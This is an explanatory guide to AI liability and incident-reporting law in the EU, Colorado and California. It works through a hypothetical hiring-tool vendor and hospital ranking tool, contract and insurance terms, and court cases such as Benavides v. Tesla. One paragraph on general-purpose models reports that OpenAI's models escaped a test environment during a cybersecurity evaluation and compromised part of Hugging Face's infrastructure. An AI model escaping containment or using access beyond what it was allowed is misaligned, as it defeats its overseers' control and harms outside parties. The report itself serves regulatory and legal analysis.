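A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). For a hiring tool, the relevant harm is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the law against discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Incident | Latest date for the developer's report |
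|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

These are outer limits. The developer must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first.

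The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A vendor therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before then. Systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 remain outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to avoid significant changes to old products, and an employer should ask when its version went on sale.

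Version 4.0 of the hypothetical tool goes on sale after the start date. Assume that its new language model counts as a significant change in design, that the vendor sent only the notice about "improved accuracy", and that the Dublin office switched to it in January.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | Recruiters would interview seven of the random 100. One of them presses Pause and calls the vendor. |
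| Wednesday 8 March | Five of the seven prove to be women with long career gaps. The employer's lawyers conclude that the tool has probably caused unlawful discrimination. The employer tells the vendor, then the Irish authority, and keeps the tool suspended. |
| Friday 10 March | The vendor reproduces the fault, preserves a copy of version 4.0 and sends the authority an incomplete first report. |
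| Tuesday 14 March | The vendor finds the same pattern at customers in France, Germany and Spain. |
| Thursday 16 March | The two-day limit expires if this is a widespread infringement, which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. |
| Friday 17 March | The Irish authority must have taken appropriate measures, seven days after receiving the vendor's report. |
| Thursday 23 March | The ordinary 15-day limit expires, counted from 8 March. |

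An authority could argue that the employer became aware on 6 March, which would move the ordinary limit to 21 March. Article 73 also refers to awareness by the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer", so the vendor's time limit may start before the vendor itself becomes aware. The vendor avoids both arguments by reporting on 10 March.

The vendor must inform the authorities before it changes the system, even to repair it, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can return customers to version 3.2 while it keeps the faulty version intact.

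If the same company or corporate group had built both the language model and the hiring tool, the report would normally go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

The Act called for guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September, and no final version seemed to be available by early December 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the draft's examples suggest the Commission wants a broad duty to report. Under Article 73, operators in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would report only breaches of fundamental rights.

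Separate provisions cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Even when a model developer reports an incident to the regulator, the vendor may not hear about it, so the vendor should ask the developer to notify it directly of any incident that affects its product.

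### The US task force's demand

On 9 October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure of a breach by saying, "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." It said they must then take "swift, decisive action" to remedy harm, and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force threatened unspecified consequences, and that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to support federal action.

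A statement like this cannot create a legal duty by itself. The quoted passage does not define an incident, name the recipient of the disclosure or set a deadline in days, so a company could not easily tell whether it had complied. Large developers that want the administration's goodwill still have a practical reason to follow it. Binding duties come from laws such as California's 2025 act on frontier models, which gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither the act nor the statement is aimed at a vendor whose hiring tool has started to reject more women.

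### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk;
- gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so.

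A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the developer assessed. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new assessment. Schnurr notes that EU guidance on product rules allows a company to reuse tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

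Under Colorado's act, a person who makes an "intentional and substantial modification" to software becomes a developer if the change turns the software into a tool that the act covers. Such a modification is a deliberate change that materially alters the software's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. The enacted text keeps the exclusion for companies that build only for internal use.

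A third test applies to general-purpose models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

| Change by the invented employer | Article 25 | Colorado | Compute threshold |
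|---|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the tool | Becomes the provider | Not a developer, because the use is the same | Not met: no training |
| Adds performance reviews and ranks staff for redundancy | Probably becomes the provider | Probably excluded as internal use | Not met: no training |
| Retrains the language model on 100,000 past applications | Becomes the provider if the change affects compliance and the vendor had not planned for it | Not a developer, because the use is the same | Not met: about 0.002% of the original |

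The first change is the easiest to make by accident, since an employer may only want its own logo on the recruiters' screen. In this case, Article 25 lets the vendor and the employer allocate the duties differently by contract, so they should agree on who has which duties before the employer adds its logo.

The second change resembles one of Schnurr's examples, in which a retailer reconfigures a screening tool to evaluate current employees for promotion and feeds it their performance reviews. Schnurr considers such changes likely to be substantial if they were not foreseen in the first assessment.

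For the third change, suppose the language model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the developer used 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is one-third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If each application has 1,000 tokens and the employer trains on all of them three times, it uses 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold is nearly 17,000 times higher. Hardly any employer will become the provider of a general-purpose model this way. The test for substantial modification matters far more, because even a small amount of retraining can change which applicants a tool rejects.

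Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr asks whether an employer substantially modifies a tool by adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page, or by extending the tool from one kind of job to all jobs. The answer depends largely on how much the vendor's first assessment covered. A broad assessment takes more testing but leaves customers free to adjust the tool, while under a narrow one, changing an ordinary setting may count as a substantial modification. The employer should ask which settings the assessment covers and have someone approve any change outside them, partly because a company that substantially modifies a product may also become liable for harm the product causes.

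When the employer becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but must still help the employer. Since July 2026, Article 25 has expressly required the vendor to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A breach can now lead to a fine. The duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception does not clearly cover a tool that was already high-risk, so the hypothetical vendor may have to help an employer that used the tool for redundancy decisions even though the vendor had excluded that use.

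In Colorado, the same situation could leave nobody with the developer's duties. Byte Back (2026) lists an exclusion for an earlier developer when an unaffiliated party modifies its product to change the intended use. If the Denver office reworks the tool to choose which staff to make redundant, the vendor may therefore no longer be its developer, and the employer may rely on the exclusion for internal use. The employer would still have to give its staff notices and a human review, but no company would have to document the new tool's limits for the people who use it.

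## Dividing liability by contract and by statute

The hypothetical vendor and employer can agree in the purchase contract which of them will bear most kinds of loss, and each usually tries to leave as much as possible with the other. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A rejected applicant or an injured patient has signed nothing, so statutes and court rulings determine what each company owes them. Some statutes also override what the companies have agreed.

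### What the contract can settle

| Term | What it does | What the invented employer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises a fact about the product | Error rates no worse than those in the guide, measured by an agreed test |
| Liability cap | Limits what one party can recover from the other | A higher limit for discrimination claims and data breaches |
| Indemnity | Makes one party cover the other's losses or legal liability | Cover for claims that result from the tool's design |
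| Audit right | Lets the customer or an outside assessor inspect the vendor's evidence | Test results by group, and the version of the language model in use |
| Access to logs | Gives the customer the records of what the tool did | Export at any time, and storage for as long as someone could sue |
| Insurance clause | Requires a party to hold insurance | Proof of a policy that does not exclude AI |

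A warranty is useful only if the parties can tell when the vendor has broken it. Suppose the vendor promises that the tool will miss no more than 10% of qualified applicants, and the employer checks this each year on 200 labelled applications. If 22 of those applicants are qualified, the tool fails the check if it misses three or more. But version 3.2 missed 16 of 220 in the vendor's own test, or about 7%, and a tool with that error rate would still fail the check about one time in five. To avoid disputes over results that may be due to chance, the companies should agree on a larger sample or a margin of error before they sign.

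Most vendors limit what a customer can recover if the vendor breaks a promise. In 2025, Stanford's CodeX centre published figures from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts. In those figures, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped their customers'. Large customers may negotiate better terms. Vendors have a good reason to want some cap, because one fault in a tool with 1,000 customers could produce 1,000 claims. That does not justify every low cap, particularly when the vendor knew of the fault.

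In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability, with some exceptions, to the fees a customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies also promised to defend business customers against claims that the models' output infringed intellectual property rights. This indemnity would not protect an employer against a job applicant's claim that a model's ranking was discriminatory.

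If the hypothetical vendor accepts €1 million of liability to the employer but can recover only a year's fees from the model developer, it bears the difference even when the language model caused the problem. It should compare the caps in the two contracts before it offers the employer a higher one.

Consumers rarely get to negotiate. JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses caused by their own AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). By late November, Citi and Bank of America were also warning customers that they could be liable for their agents' mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

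US federal law limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank's terms cannot override that limit. But a customer who gave an AI agent access to the account may struggle to show that the agent's transfers were unauthorised. The customer would then have to seek compensation from the agent's maker, whose own terms may cap its liability.

### Insurance and its AI exclusions

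An indemnity is worth no more than its provider can pay, so a careful buyer also asks for proof of insurance. The buyer then has to read the exclusions, because some insurers have started to remove AI from their policies.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at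 that time.

Insurers can usually cover one hospital's mistake from the premiums of hundreds of others. They have reason to worry if all those hospitals use the same model, because one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once.

Other insurers sell cover for poor AI performance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A developer that wants this cover needs reliable test results from before release, because the insurer has to know what performance to expect.

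The hypothetical employer and vendor need different insurance policies. The employer's general liability policy is unlikely to cover a discrimination claim by an applicant, so it should check its employment practices policy. The vendor should check its cover for professional mistakes. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an insurance trade press release, tells brokers to review businesses' existing policies because the country's new product liability act may create gaps in their cover.

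### Who pays when one party is bankrupt

In the earlier example of a hospital whose ranking tool puts urgent patients too low on a list, a patient suffers a loss of €1,000,000. The court finds the developer 30% at fault because it left a known weakness out of the instructions. It finds the hospital 70% at fault because its staff did not recheck waiting patients. The hospital is bankrupt and has no insurance.

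Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The patient recovers €300,000 from the developer and never receives the other €700,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient may recover the whole €1,000,000 from the developer. The developer can then claim €700,000 from the hospital, but the claim is worthless.

Now suppose the contract between the hospital and the developer caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, which are €50,000. The patient did not sign the contract, so the cap changes neither result. The cap matters when the patient recovers everything from a solvent hospital. The hospital would normally claim €300,000 back from the developer, but if the cap covers such claims, it gets only €50,000.

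| Situation | Patient receives | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, hospital bankrupt | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several liability, hospital bankrupt | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several liability, both solvent, no cap | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| Joint and several liability, both solvent, €50,000 cap, patient sues the hospital | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | €950,000 |

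If the patient sued the solvent developer instead, the cap would not protect the hospital, because it limits only what the developer owes. The developer would pay €1,000,000 and recover €700,000 from the hospital. The patient's choice of defendant would move €250,000 from one company to the other. The companies can avoid this by agreeing that each will bear its own share of any award, whoever pays first, and by excluding such claims from the cap.

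### Colorado divides discrimination damages by fault

Under the Colorado act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer or a deployer may be liable when someone sues under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws over a decision that an automated tool materially influenced. The court must divide fault between them "based on their relative fault for the violation". If an applicant sues an employer, the employer can still ask the court to bring in the vendor under the ordinary rules of procedure.

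The act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. In injury cases, Colorado generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, except when defendants deliberately acted together. If a court applied the same approach to a discrimination claim, a job applicant would recover only the vendor's share when the employer is bankrupt.

The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used its tool in a way that the vendor "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If the Denver office uses the hiring tool to choose staff for redundancy, which the guide excludes, the vendor is not liable under these rules. But any one item in the list is enough, so the exclusion would not protect the vendor if it had shown that use in a sales demonstration.

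Under the Colorado statute, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, and the court must still compare the fault of the two companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) goes further than the statute in saying that the developer would be liable when a tool is used as intended and the results are still discriminatory. An employer that followed the developer's guide while its own selection rates for women fell month after month could still bear much of the blame.

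#### Which indemnities are void

Many vendors would like customers to cover every claim that arises from a hiring decision. Colorado's act makes such a term "contrary to public policy and void" if it protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own acts or omissions in breach of the state's anti-discrimination laws. An employer therefore cannot pass the cost of its own discrimination to the vendor either. The ban also covers any other contract between the two, so they cannot move the term to a side agreement.

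A developer can still rely on an indemnity if it met its documentation duties under the act and the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The hypothetical vendor could therefore require the employer to cover claims about redundancies, provided the vendor had supplied the required documents. This gives vendors a financial reason to write good instructions.

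The companies should put any promise about discrimination claims in a separate clause. The act voids "the provision", so a court might strike out the whole of a broad clause that also covers data breaches and copyright. The ban does not mention liability caps, and the act otherwise leaves commercial terms enforceable. A cap on the refund for a faulty product should therefore be enforceable, but a cap that makes the employer pay for the vendor's discrimination might not be. Both companies can still buy insurance.

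The act's exemption for health-care organisations and their suppliers does not apply to the section on liability, so a court could still divide fault between a Denver hospital and a software supplier in a discrimination case, even though the supplier owed the hospital no documents.

#### The x.AI lawsuit and the attorney general's rules

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) gives 27 April 2026 as the date of the federal court order that still blocked the attorney general's enforcement on 3 December. x.AI and the attorney general jointly asked for the delay, which covers investigations as well as lawsuits (Davis Wright Tremaine). The order applies to the repealed act and any replacement passed in the same session, so it also covers the new act.

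The order restrains only the attorney general. Applicants can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination laws, so employers should not assume the lawsuit protects them from all claims.

The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November, could also affect these private claims. The liability section applies only if a tool materially influenced the decision. A court may well use the rules' presumption about material influence, though the attorney general wrote it for public enforcement.

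### California bars the defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

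Under the law, the vendor can therefore still argue that the employer ignored its instructions, and the employer can still argue that the vendor concealed a weakness. Neither can defend itself by arguing that the software made its own decision. The law creates no new claim and does not divide fault between the companies. Colorado's act similarly provides that using an automated tool is no defence to liability under existing law.

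California's older rules on shared fault would divide the patient's loss differently from either method in the table. In a negligence case, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for losses such as pain and suffering. Suppose €600,000 of the patient's loss is medical costs and lost income, and €400,000 is pain and suffering. The developer would owe the full €600,000 and 30% of the €400,000, or €720,000 in total.

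### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 on strict liability for defective products. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. (The original text began "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither set of rules. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

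Under the directive, software counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union adds that courts should treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover dangerous advice in an e-book.

#### Who is liable

| Party in the hospital case | Liable under the directive? | Possible way out |
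|---|---|---|
| Company that built the ranking tool | Yes, including for a defective language model it chose to integrate | It could not have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available |
| Developer of the language model | Yes, if the model was defective and made the tool defective | The defect came from the tool's design or the tool maker's instructions |
| University that released a free, open-source model outside any business | No | Not needed |
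| EU importer or authorised representative of a foreign developer | Yes, alongside the developer | The importer did not place the tool on the market |
| Consultancy that substantially modifies the tool outside the developer's control and supplies it | Yes, as manufacturer of the modified tool | The defect is in a part it did not change |
| Hospital that only uses the tool | No | Not needed |

If a company builds a commercial tool on the university's free model, the company alone is liable for the model's defects. This liability is another factor to consider before choosing a free model over a paid one. The directive relies mainly on product safety law, such as the AI Act, for its tests of modifications.

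#### What counts as a defect

A product must provide both the safety that people are entitled to expect and the safety that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use can include a lapse of concentration, so the developer could still be liable if a nurse failed to notice a warning at the end of a night shift.

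Good instructions help, but according to the recitals, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a developer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The developer of the ranking tool should therefore disclose the weakness and also fix it if it can.

Several of the other factors matter particularly for AI:

- If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as with a sepsis alarm, the court considers its failure to do so.
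- The court considers a product's ability to learn after release. A developer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
- A developer that can still update its software cannot escape liability by showing that a bad update created the defect after the sale, or that the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety.

Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Without this rule, developers might hesitate to publish improvements.

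#### How claimants can prove their case

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be almost impossible for many patients, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can therefore order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts unless the developer disproves them.

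| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The developer fails to disclose the evidence |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The product was defective | It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage |
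| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, but the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and the patient can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

Record-keeping also affects liability. A product that lacks legally required logging can count as breaking a mandatory safety rule, and the AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A developer that deletes its logs after 12 months could therefore lack the evidence to rebut a presumption years later.

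#### What damage it covers, and what contracts cannot change

The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. As ActuIA notes, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

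A rejected applicant in Dublin would therefore have to rely on equality law, and the employer would have to rely on the purchase contract to recover the cost of a bad hire.

When several companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, each may have to pay the whole amount. A company's liability to the injured person is also not reduced if someone the directive doesn't cover contributed to the harm. If the hospital's ranking tool was defective, the patient can recover the full €1,000,000 from the developer, even though the hospital's staff were mainly at fault. The court may reduce the award only for the fault of the patient or of someone for whom the patient is responsible.

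No contract can limit what the injured person recovers, and member states cannot set a ceiling either. The €50,000 cap affects only the claims between the developer and the hospital, which national law governs. Under the directive, a company that integrates a small software company's software into its own product may agree in advance not to recover its losses from the small company. The injured patient can still sue the small company.

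#### Why most deployers fall outside it

The directive makes companies liable for making or supplying a product, and most deployers do neither. A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, puts its own name on someone else's, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. Otherwise, a harmed patient has to sue the hospital under national law and usually has to prove that its staff were careless, without the directive's presumptions. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault claims, but later withdrew it. Its absence has led to calls for new legislation (Jahangir 2026, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

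This often makes the developer the easier target, even when the hospital did more to cause the harm. The developer's best protection is a clear contractual right to recover the hospital's share, backed by proof that the hospital can pay it.

#### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive's rules into national law. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

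Germany has passed its new product liability act in time. Its parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and approved the act that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas (2026)) reports that the act applies to apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

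Austria is likely to be late in transposing the EU Product Liability Directive. Its consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. For other countries, including Ireland, companies can start with Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which tracks all 27 member states, and then check the national legislation.

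A delay in transposing the directive can harm claimants, because a person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret the country's existing act in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If the same ranking tool injured patients in Munich and Vienna in January, only the patient in Munich could be sure of benefiting from the new presumptions. A developer that sells in both countries should still prepare for the new rules in both, because it will need the same logs and test records in Austria once the directive is transposed there.

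## How courts decide claims against developers and deployers

No court has decided a case under Colorado's new act or the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, because neither was in force by early December 2026. In AI cases, judges have had to apply older law, mostly on negligence, defective products, discrimination and misleading statements.

In a US negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. A developer that followed industry practice can use that as evidence of care, but a court may decide that the whole industry was careless. Even in a strict liability claim, the claimant must prove that the defect caused the harm.

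### How far each case has gone

Several of the best-known AI cases never reached a verdict. When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a claim at the start, the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim. If the judge refuses to dismiss it, the legal theory is arguable, but nobody has proved any facts. At summary judgment, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the claimant. A verdict settles the facts only for the parties to that case, and other trial judges do not have to follow it. A settlement usually does not determine who was at fault.

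| Case | Stage | What it has established |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Verdict for the victims, under appeal | A jury found Tesla partly responsible for one crash |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Early ruling, then settlement | One judge was willing to treat a chatbot app as a product |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Early rulings | A vendor may have to answer a discrimination claim as the employers' agent |
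| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Final decision of a small-claims tribunal | The airline owed one passenger compensation |
| German case on Google's AI summaries | Court ruling of June 2026 | One court held Google liable for what its summaries said |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar suits | Pending | Nothing yet about fault |
| US states' suits against OpenAI | Pending | Nothing yet about fault |

### Was the product defective?

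Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so the tests vary by state. Most states recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect affects one item that differs from its intended design, such as a car with a badly fitted brake. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so claimants usually have to challenge the design or the warnings.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

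Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a warning does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

Suppose the invented hospital ranking tool has a weakness that seriously injures ten patients a year across all its customers, with an average loss of $300,000 each. A clear warning would prevent three of the injuries. A design change costing $500,000 a year would prevent five of the remaining seven and save $1.5 million, so the developer could hardly justify relying on the warning alone. The answer might be different if the change made the tool overlook other urgent patients. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but experts on each side argue about the same costs and benefits.

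#### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through a stop sign at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the driver, McGee, had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of owning the car. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and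 back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the feature. A developer with records like these will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse.

The victims' lawyers proposed three design changes, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal:

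- software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads;
- a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that under Florida law a product is judged by what was technically possible when it was made. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. These objections are reasonable for the third change but weaker for the other two, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver.

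Tesla has a better argument on causation. The victims' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for the phone even without Autopilot, and McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely. But Judge Beth Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. An injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially, so the driver's carelessness did not automatically clear Tesla.

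The victims also argued that software mistakes in AI might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom rejected that claim because nothing suggested that the car's Autopilot differed from Tesla's design.

### Was the warning adequate?

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom asked instead whether people would know the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's own marketing made that danger less obvious. Tesla had told viewers in an earlier video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

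There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, but it still weakened Tesla's defence that the danger was obvious, because the test is what a reasonable person would know, not what one driver had seen. The victims' separate claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because Tesla had made no statement to them that they had relied on.

Bloom then considered the messages on the car's screen, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. She regarded them as closer to instructions than warnings, because under Florida law a warning should also state the serious harm that could follow if the user does not comply. In the hospital example, "Recheck waiting patients every 30 minutes" would also leave out the harm. A better version would add that the tool sometimes ranks a patient with sepsis too low, and that the patient could die without prompt treatment.

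The manual described the risk of death, and its wording seemed clear, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, this normally defeats a claim that the wording was inadequate, unless the way the manufacturer presented the warning kept the user from reading it. One of the victims' experts testified that the manual, which drivers had to open on the car's touchscreen, was hard to get to. Bloom left the question to the jury. An AI developer that puts a crucial limit deep in a reference document could face the same argument.

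### What Tesla had to pay

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla had to pay its share of the compensatory damages, which make up for the victims' losses, and all of the punitive damages, which punish the defendant.

| Part of the award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Loss suffered by Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
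| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports the amount for the parents, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's shares of the damages. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, so the headline figure is a poor guide to what a developer would pay for a similar injury without punitive damages.

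The result would probably have been different if McGee had been the injured person. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. The victims were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, like a patient whose hospital misuses a ranking tool.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that liability would discourage companies from adding safety features. It also argued that Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court had rejected them earlier that year on nearly identical evidence about Autopilot. Tesla added that Florida law in any case caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce them from $200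 million to about $128 million and the whole award to about $170 million.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal seemed to be undecided in early December. The punitive award seems more likely to be overturned than the finding that Tesla shared the blame, because it depends on a much stricter standard of misconduct.

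Courts can also penalize companies for mishandling logs. Electrek reports that the judge in this case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

### Did the user's misuse break the chain?

A developer may admit that its product contributed to the harm but argue that the user's conduct was the real cause. US courts generally accept this as a complete defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable. In California, the misuse must be so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages, because the jury may assign part of the fault to the user.

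*Raine v. OpenAI* tests how far a developer's terms of use can support this defence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *Complaint*, his parents allege design defects and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

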